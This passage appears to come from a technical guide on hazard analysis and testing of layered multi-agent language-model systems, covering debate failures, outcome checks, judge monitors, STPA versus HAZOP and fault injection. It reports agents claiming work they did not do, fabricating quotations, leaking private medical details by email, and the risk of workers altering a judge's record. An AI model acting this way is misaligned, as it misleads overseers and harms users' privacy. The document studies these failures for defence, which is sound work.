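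*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compares 3,211 failed debates with 500 that ended correctly. Wang and colleagues had no such comparison with successful runs. In each debate, several agents answered the same question and revised their answers over two or more rounds. Most of these agents were peers rather than arranged in layers, but like agents in layers, they depended on one another's reports.

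| Type of error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Recovery or correction | 37% | 94% |
| Premature agreement | 20% | 71% |
| Persistent wrong framing of the question | 8% | 60% |

Ordinary reasoning errors were equally common in both groups of debates, but in the failed debates the agents did not correct them. This difference follows partly from the definitions, since agents that correct their errors usually end with the right answer. But the equal error rates suggest that preventing individual mistakes is less important than making sure they are corrected.

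Outnumbered agents that began with the right answer changed the group's answer in 5.8% of debates and failed to do so in 13.5%. Increasing the group from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. Reasoning errors became rarer, but groups lost correct minority answers more often. Adding a hierarchy stopped some groups from switching back and forth between answers but did not reduce failures overall.

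Giving the agents a tool to retrieve evidence helped much more, cutting the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require several linked facts. Pitre and colleagues also advise against using an agent's stated confidence to decide which agent to believe, because agents became more confident even when they were wrong.

### Checking the outcome itself

When a layer reports a command as if it were an outcome, the most direct remedy is to measure the outcome. After Three Mile Island, the NRC's *Task II.D* called for nuclear plants to show the position of relief and safety valves in the control room. In the running example, a position sensor on the reactor's coolant valve would show whether the valve was open. A flow meter would be better, because it would also reveal a blocked pipe behind an open valve.

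Software often makes these errors easy to find. In *Beyond the All-in-One Agent*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a test in which 11 agents work in six departments of a simulated company. Each agent can use only the tools for its own role and must delegate other work. For tasks such as opening a support ticket or scheduling a meeting, a program checks whether the company's databases changed as expected during the run, so an agent that only claims to have opened the ticket fails.

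Yu and colleagues use this check to score agents, but a supervisor could also use it during operation. After a subagent reports a new ticket, ordinary code can look up the ticket and compare its customer, priority and description with the request. The code needs only read access to the database, and the check does not depend on how the subagent words its report.

However, the check has to test for the result the user wanted. The agent that renamed its own account would have passed a check that the account's new name was "Alex Turner", but a check that Alex had received the question would have caught the error on the first turn of waiting. When no company database can confirm an answer, such as the publication year of a novel, a supervisor has to judge it by the evidence for it.

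### Passing evidence with the claim

A subagent that returns only "2015" gives the orchestrator no way to judge the answer. A more useful report would include:

- the answer and the exact question it answers
- the source, with a short quotation that supports the answer
- anything found that contradicts it
- pages or tools that failed

This doesn't have to undo the savings from delegation. Suppose five subagents each read 12,000 tokens of web pages. Sending all of it to the orchestrator would add 60,000 tokens to its context, while five 200-token reports would add only 1,000.

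A program can also confirm that the source contains the quoted words, which would expose an invented quotation. This check would not show that the source concerns the right book, or that the subagent had quoted the strongest evidence against its answer. Wang and colleagues judged that a record of where each stored fact came from would have been the most direct control in 20 of the 95 runs, more than for any other control. Most of these failures were fabrications, which a rule against storing any claim without a source would have blocked.

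Information also needs to reach the lower layers. In 20% of the runs of one system in their study, the manager gave its team the wrong task at the start, for example by garbling the description. A simple precaution is to attach the user's original words to every subtask. If the subagent that looked up the song had seen the other four titles, it might have inferred that the user probably meant a book. No one has tested this precaution in the search experiment, though doing so would take little effort.

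### A judge that reads what the worker ignored

If agents tend to ignore contrary evidence, a separate judge can look for it. The judge has to read the raw record of searches and tool results, because a summary may have left out the relevant part. Wang and colleagues estimate that such a judge could have addressed the error in 70 of the 95 runs (74%). A clear statement of the task and its limits, fixed at the start, could have addressed it in 67%, and checking beliefs against the environment before acting on them in 43%. These figures are based on the annotating model's assessments of what would have helped. The researchers did not rerun any system with a judge in place.

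A judge also raises false alarms, and how many depends on the successful runs, which the study leaves out. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 runs fail and that 72% of the failures, or 144, contain contrary evidence. If the judge recognises half of these, it correctly stops 72 runs. If 30% of the 800 successful runs also contain something that looks like contrary evidence, and the judge objects to half of those, it raises 120 false alarms. Then 72 of 192 alarms, or 38%, are justified. If 5% of the successful runs contained such apparent evidence, there would be 20 false alarms and 78% of alarms would be justified. Before adding a judge, a designer can estimate this percentage from a sample of successful runs. The designer can also inject known failures to measure how many the judge catches.

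The available evidence does not suggest that a general-purpose language model would do this job well without preparation. Pitre and colleagues tested whether a monitor could predict, one round ahead, that a debate was about to agree too early. A language-model judge was right in 53% of debates, barely better than chance. A small statistical model that used only changes in the answers and confidence levels, not the text of the messages, was right in 66%. Predicting an error is harder than finding one in a finished record, so a judge of completed work may do better.

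Like any checker, the judge should preferably run on a different model from the agents it checks. Isolation between agents has failed in practice, so engineers should also test that the workers cannot access the judge's instructions or alter the record the judge reads.

When a judge finds an error, the system has to remove the false belief as well as change the next step. If a worker's notes contain a wrong publication year, the orchestrator should delete it along with every conclusion that used it, which is possible only if the notes record where each conclusion came from. Restarting from an earlier point is often not enough. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring an agent's own state to the moment before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the restarted agent would have followed the same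 faulty instructions.

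## Analysing and testing the whole hierarchy

A layered system can fail because the plan or the task description is wrong, even if every agent follows its instructions. Checking each part separately can miss such faults, and in physical systems it can miss the cause of an accident.

### Accidents in which no part fails

In *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA), analysts list the ways each part of a system can fail, such as a valve that sticks or a sensor that reads zero, and work out what each failure would do to the system. Leveson and Thomas (2018) object in the *STPA Handbook* that this works only if accidents begin with a failure and if the parts behave the same way together as they do alone.

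The Mars Polar Lander may have been lost even though its sensors, software and engines all met their specifications. The software had to shut down the descent engines when sensitive sensors in the lander's legs detected touchdown. Those sensors also produced a false signal when the legs unfolded, which engineers expected but the software requirements didn't mention. The most likely explanation for the loss is that the software, which started reading the sensors early to even out the load on the processor, treated the false signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. This is unconfirmed because the lander sent no data during its descent.

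In their example from Moscow in 2012, a safeguard kept a Tupolev airliner's thrust reversers from deploying. The reversers, which slow the aircraft after landing, deploy only when switches detect weight on the wheels. The aircraft touched down so softly in a crosswind that the switches did not activate. Expecting reverse thrust, the pilots increased engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft instead accelerated forwards and hit a highway embankment.

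The cooled reactor can fail in the same way. Suppose it is at 80 °C with the coolant valve at 90%, because the cooling surfaces have fouled as much as engineers expect between cleanings. The supervisor raises the setpoint to 85 °C, which is within its permitted range. If v is the present valve opening and T the present temperature, the opening needed to hold the new temperature is

v_new = v · 2^((T_new − T)/10) · (T − 20)/(T_new − 20)

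As before, the reaction rate doubles every 10 °C (the middle factor), and a hotter reactor loses more heat to the cooling water (the last factor). The result is 117%, more than the valve can provide. The temperature loop lets the reactor warm up as ordered, and above about 82 °C even a fully open valve cannot stop the temperature from rising. The trip shuts the reaction down at 95 °C.

The supervisor, loop, valve and thermometer have all worked as specified. An FMEA would cover what happens if the valve sticks, but this valve opens fully on command.

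### How system-theoretic process analysis works

Leveson's alternative, *system-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), treats an accident as a failure of control. Either a controller gave a command that was unsafe in the circumstances, or a safe command did not take effect. The analysis has four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them.
2. Draw the controllers, their commands and their feedback.
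3. Find the circumstances in which each command would be unsafe.
4. Find out why a controller might give an unsafe command, or why a safe one might have no effect.

A *loss* is any outcome that the people involved cannot accept. A *hazard* is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss in the worst conditions. Thomas's *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial* includes an exercise on a cooled reactor containing a toxic catalyst. The losses are deaths from toxic exposure and economic loss, and the hazards are a release of the chemical and an inability to produce. "Valve failure" would not count as a hazard because it is only one possible cause of a hazard, and analysts who start with it could overlook the others.

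In the running example, the losses are injury and a spoiled batch. One hazard is that the reaction gives off more heat than the cooling can remove, and another is that the product gets hotter than 87 °C. Reversing a hazard gives a *constraint*. For the first hazard, the constraint is that the cooling must always be able to remove more heat than the reaction gives off.

The second step produces a diagram with the controllers in order of authority, commands pointing down and feedback pointing up. The reactor's diagram contains the following:

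| Controller | Commands it sends | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Planning layer | Batches and their order | Finished batches and stocks |
| Language-model supervisor | Temperature setpoint | Temperature and product quality, hourly |
| Temperature loop | Coolant valve opening | Current temperature |
| Trip | Shutdown | Temperature from its own thermometer |

The diagram already reveals the gap that hid the fouling: the supervisor receives no feedback about the valve.

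In the third step, analysts consider four ways in which each command could be unsafe:

- The controller does not give it when it is needed.
- The controller gives it when it is harmful.
- The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The controller stops it too soon or continues it too long.

Each entry must describe the circumstances that make the command unsafe, since designers would not include a command that was always unsafe. Analysts list an unsafe command even if a safeguard should catch it, so they still list a dangerous setpoint when the trip is there to stop it. Unlike layer of protection analysis, STPA does not estimate how often accidents will happen.

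The fourth step is to look inside the controllers. According to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), each controller has a *process model*, which is its picture of the process, and a *control algorithm*, which chooses commands based on that picture. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) attributes the loss of the lander to a wrong process model. The model indicated that the spacecraft was on the ground, so the algorithm turned off the engines, as it should have done for a spacecraft that had landed.

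### Four unsafe commands from the reactor's supervisor

The table applies the four types to the supervisor's one command. The limits are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Unsafe command | Requirement | Test in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the setpoint when the coolant valve is nearly fully open | Raise it only if v_new is at most 90% | With the valve at 75% and the reactor at 80 °C, ask for faster production; the setpoint must not rise to 85 °C |
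| Fails to lower the setpoint when the valve passes 90% at 85 °C | Lower it to 80 °C within 5 minutes | Increase the heat of reaction gradually until the valve passes 90% |
| Corrects the setpoint before the loop has responded | Do not raise it again within 25 minutes of a change | Report 82.75 °C two minutes after a change from 80 °C to 85 °C |
| Ends a period at 80 °C too soon | Return to 85 °C only after the valve has stayed at or below 69% for 25 minutes | Let the heat fall briefly and rise again; in another run, restart the language model during the period |

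The first test uses a 75% opening because it looks safe, although holding 85 °C would require 98%. The 69% in the last row is the opening at 80 °C that corresponds to 90% at 85 °C. The restart tests whether the model retains the information that it lowered the setpoint for a reason.

Writing the requirements down together exposes two problems. First, a supervisor that acts once an hour cannot lower the setpoint within five minutes, so either an alert must prompt it when the valve passes 90%, or ordinary code in a faster layer must lower the setpoint. Second, a 25-minute ban on all changes would block an urgent reduction, so the waiting period must apply only to increases.

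A program between the supervisor and the loop can enforce the limits on increases. Engineers should test it by sending it forbidden setpoints directly, and should also check that it lets good commands through. With the valve at 60%, holding 85 °C would require opening it only to 78%, so a program that blocked the increase would reduce production for no reason.

The search for causes then explains why the supervisor might raise the setpoint with the valve at 90%:

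- The hourly report does not include the valve position.
- The report gives the position that the controller ordered, or one that is an hour old.
- The prompt asks for the fastest production and does not mention cooling.
- The model has the correct position and does not use it, as agents in the 95-run study often failed to act on contrary evidence.

A poor sensor, a faulty prompt and an old reading each need a different remedy. The analysis also has to cover safe commands that have no effect. For example, the supervisor may lower the setpoint after an operator has switched the loop to manual control, so it should read back the setpoint and check that the temperature falls.

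### Comparison with HAZOP

The process industry more often uses a *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP), which Pasman and Rogers call the industry's most important tool for identifying risks. The chemical company ICI developed the method in the 1960s. A team goes through the plant's diagrams section by section and applies guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "other than" to each flow, temperature or pressure. For "no flow" in the cooling line, for example, the team discusses what could stop the water and what would happen next. Pasman and Rogers note that the reviews take a lot of effort.

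Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found, plus many more, at much lower cost. Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues (2023), in *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System*, point out that the STPA handbook gives no direct references for this claim. In their own comparison, three researchers applied STPA and two others applied HAZOP to driverless container carriers that share roads with trucks and pedestrians. The two analyses took about the same time and found mostly similar scenarios, partly because HAZOP guide words such as "early" and "late" resemble STPA's four types of unsafe control action.

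The methods differed mainly in their assumptions. HAZOP examines deviations from the intended design, so it does not help to find hazards in the design itself. STPA also covers hazards in a system that works as designed, and it includes checking whether feedback confirms that a command took effect. However, STPA required a much deeper understanding of the method than HAZOP did, and its last step had less guidance than the earlier ones. The evidence is limited to five researchers' judgements about one system, with no count of the hazards each method found.

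In *System theory based hazard analysis applied to the process industry*, Rodríguez and Díaz (2016) applied STPA to a cooled polymerisation reactor much like the running example. They added "more" and "less" to the four types because a control valve is rarely just open or closed. Leveson and Thomas treat these as subcategories of a harmful command, so the two schemes differ mostly in their labels.

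Their table covered two feeds and one coolant valve, each in four possible states, for 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations. Of these, 18 were hazardous, and in all 18 both feeds were flowing with too little cooling or none. Shutting off either feed makes the reactor safe, so that is a possible remedy. But such tables grow quickly. A reactor with five valves, each in three possible states, needed 3⁵ = 243 rows. The handbook's tables are much shorter because they have one row per command and list only the circumstances that matter.

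HAZOP also found a hazard that the STPA missed. The guide words "other than" prompted the question of what would happen if water entered an oil vaporiser instead of oil. The STPA table had no row for that because it covered only the amounts that the valves let through. The reactor table also has a gap, since it treats extra cooling as always safe. Whichever method is used, the analyst needs to know the chemistry, because in some reactors overcooling lets unreacted material build up, which then reacts all at once when the temperature recovers.

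For a layered plant, it is reasonable to keep HAZOP for materials and equipment and use STPA for the commands and reports between layers. The supervisor in the example has only one command, so its table is short.

### STPA for learned and language-model controllers

Researchers have recently applied STPA to AI systems. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) found several unsafe versions of each control action it examined. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) values the method because an unsafe command can result even when every component in the loop works properly.

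*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case in software. A calendar agent can list events, change them and send emails. A user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails a colleague to explain why. No tool malfunctions, but the email discloses private medical information.

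Doshi and colleagues used STPA to derive two requirements: notification emails must leave out private information unless the user authorises its inclusion, and the agent must promptly notify the other attendees of every change. They turned these into rules for a program outside the agent that would check every tool call before it ran. The program can block a call, require one, allow one without asking the user, or ask the user to confirm it. The two rules could conflict if the agent wrote private details into a required email, so the agent also needs a permitted alternative, such as sending only the new time.

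They tested the rules in a formal model, using a program that examines every possible sequence of calls up to a fixed length. Without the rules, the program quickly found a leak. With them, it found none, and the modelled agent could still do useful work, such as rescheduling events and notifying people. The researchers had not yet built the checker, the program that would enforce the rules in real agents. The rules also depend on correct labels. If a calendar tool labels a medical appointment "public", the checker will let the email through.

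The effort STPA requires remains an obstacle. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes the method as labour-intensive and dependent on experts. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues use language models to complete parts of the analysis and report high accuracy on existing examples.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool of this kind. The tool's controllers include the language model, the program that validates its output, the gate that releases reports and the engineer on call. The paper identifies hazards such as a report released with unresolved validation errors, an unrecorded language-model call, and an altered system description that steers the analysis. If the same model supervises the reactor and writes its hazard analysis, it may overlook the same hazard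 in both roles.

### Injecting faults at each boundary

STPA identifies what could go wrong, but not whether the finished system would handle it. Engineers can test this with *fault injection*, deliberately introducing a fault and recording what happens. In a layered system, the boundaries between layers are a good place to start. Zheng and colleagues warn that information may be lost at each boundary, so a model's good benchmark results do not establish that the whole system is safe.

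They recommend a written contract for each interface. It would specify the meaning and units of the data, how long the data remain valid, how uncertain they are and what conditions the component needs. A tester can then break each term in turn. Five basic faults for the reactor are:

| Injected fault | Example in simulation | Desired response |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong command | The supervisor sends a setpoint of 97 °C | A limiter rejects it and tells the supervisor |
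| Stale measurement | The reported valve position stays at 60% while the valve opens to 90% | The supervisor rejects the reading because of its age |
| False success report | The loop reports reaching 80 °C while the reactor is at 84 °C | The supervisor compares the report with the measured temperature |
| Delay | An order to raise the setpoint arrives after a newer order to lower it | The loop discards the older order |
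| Lost message | An order to lower the setpoint never arrives | The supervisor reads back the setpoint and sends the order again |

The stale measurement also tests the program that limits increases. Given the stale reading of 60%, the program calculates that 85 °C requires a valve position of 78% and approves the increase, although the true figure is 117%. The program works as specified, but it needs the time of the reading as well as its value.

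Some accidents need two faults at once. If each of the five faults can occur at any of three boundaries, there are 15 single faults and 105 pairs. Engineers can simulate all of them or use the STPA results to choose the most dangerous pairs. Testers should use a simulator for faults that could overheat a reactor, but they might safely delay a routine report on the real plant.

### Faults that retrying did not repair

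In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) had a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent carry out a chain of arithmetic steps, each using the result of the one before, and injected five kinds of fault into the chain. They then described the same calculation as a loan approval with four roles. Each figure comes from 30 runs.

| Injected fault | Correct final result, arithmetic | Correct final result, loan approval |
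|---|---|---|
| Tool failure | 100% | 70% |
| Ambiguous instruction | 30% | 40% |
| Corrupted context | 0% | 0% |
| Conflicting results from subagents | 0% | 0% |
| Acting too early | 0% | 0% |

When a tool failed in the arithmetic version, the agent did the calculation itself. The last three faults produced no error message, and the agent never recovered from them. Retrying only repeated the fault and delayed detection. Two other Claude models behaved similarly on the arithmetic chain, except that Opus 4.8 recovered from 10% of the conflicting results.

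The test's design explains part of this. In the arithmetic version, each step depends on the previous result, so an undetected error will affect the rest. The three hidden faults corrupted every later step. Across all the faults except tool failures, the average number of corrupted steps rose from 0.9 in three-step chains to 4.7 in seven-step chains. Chen, Gu and colleagues acknowledge that this growth is partly due to the test's design.

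In a further experiment, the agent recovered from 67% of these faults when it had permission to correct errors and a trusted copy of the earlier value. With permission alone, it recovered from 8%. This suggests that the agent could repair the faults when it had independent evidence but rarely detected them without it.

The experiment is small and artificial. A single agent played every role, and the researchers simulated faults by changing its prompt, so no messages passed between agents. The result is a good reason to test for hidden faults, but it doesn't estimate how often real systems recover from them. *OrchestraBench* also describes MAS-FIRE, an earlier test that injected 15 types of fault into three existing multi-agent systems, partly by altering the messages between agents.

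Another of its experiments shows why test cases should include misleading labels. A program that used keywords and flags to choose how to handle a task was right in all 16 cases where these matched the task and wrong in all 10 where they were misleading or missing. A test suite with only the 16 easy cases would have given it a perfect score. A language model that read the task description was right in all 26 cases. A much simpler text-matching program was also right in all 10 difficult cases, but it made a few mistakes in the easy ones.

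### Safeguards that block correct work

Safeguards can also do harm when nothing else is wrong, as the Tupolev's protection did. *Agent Mesh* (Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak, 2026) studied 147 incidents on a platform where agents write, test and repair software. In 12 of them, a safeguard blocked correct work. The most wasteful used 107 agent turns and produced no accepted changes, because a restriction based on a wrong diagnosis stopped the agent from reading or editing the one file that contained the defect.

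In another incident, the fault was in a detector that stops repairs when they make no progress. It compared the identifiers in successive failure reports. For one class of failure, the identifier was only the name of the failed check, which stayed the same whether the agent had fixed four defects or none. The detector therefore stopped every such repair in the third round. One component had improved from a crash to five failing tests and then to two, which each needed only a small correction. At its best, the run had completed all six components, but it ended with three.

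In the opposite failure, an agent made the same tool call 54 times in 11 minutes, and every call succeeded. A safeguard that counted errors therefore didn't detect the loop, which continued until a person stopped it. A useful progress signal has to change when, and only when, the work changes.

In STPA's terms, a safeguard is another controller with its own process model, and analysts should ask when its commands would be unsafe. At start-up, Shaikh and colleagues' platform runs 13 checks on work known to be correct and refuses to start if any check rejects it. The run takes about 36 milliseconds. The engineers also introduce defects to confirm that each check can still reject bad work, and they deleted two safeguards that no defect could trigger.

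They also changed the platform to give an agent a file outside the diagnosed area if it asks twice, because the diagnosis may be wrong. In one run this happened five times, including for a file whose restriction had caused the platform to lose a component the day before. Letting an agent override a limit this way is reasonable when the limit is based on a guess about where a defect lies. It would be dangerous for the reactor's trip, which a supervisor must not be able to override by asking twice.

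Shaikh and colleagues call safeguards a primary source of outages, but they attribute only 12 incidents, 8% of the total, to safeguards and don't break down the rest. The team that built the platform also diagnosed its failures, and it ran no controlled comparison. In most cases, though, the team confirmed the diagnosis by undoing the repair and reproducing the failure.

### What to measure

A fault-injection test should record at least five results:

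| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Detection rate | Share of injected faults that the system reports |
| Time to detection | Time from the injection to the first report |
| Spread | Number of later steps or layers that use the wrong information |
| Recovery | Share of faulty runs that end in the correct state |
| Needless intervention | Share of fault-free runs in which a safeguard blocks or changes correct work |

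Evaluators should report detection and recovery rates separately. A system that recovers without reporting a fault may have only masked it, leaving it in place when the next fault occurs. Evaluators should also report results separately for each type of fault. In the arithmetic test, for example, the average recovery rate was 26%, which was not representative of either tool failures or hidden faults.

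How quickly a fault must be detected depends on how much time there is to respond. After the mistaken setpoint increase to 85 °C, the fouled reactor would pass 82 °C in about three minutes. An hourly report would come far too late, so the setpoint has to be checked before it reaches the loop.

Repairs can spread the damage further. In one *Agent Mesh* incident, a fault caused by two components led the platform to reopen five, and agents damaged working code in the other three. Shaikh and colleagues propose that a future controlled experiment measure the work destroyed per fault and the actions that a retry carries out twice.

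Tests of language models also need to be repeated because the models' answers vary. A supervisor that wrongly raises the setpoint in 5% of cases has a 21% chance of passing the same test 30 times in a row. That chance falls below 5% only after 59 consecutive passes. Repeated runs can be inexpensive for short tasks. The model calls for all the *OrchestraBench* experiments cost about $4. Engineers have to repeat the runs whenever they change the model or its prompt.
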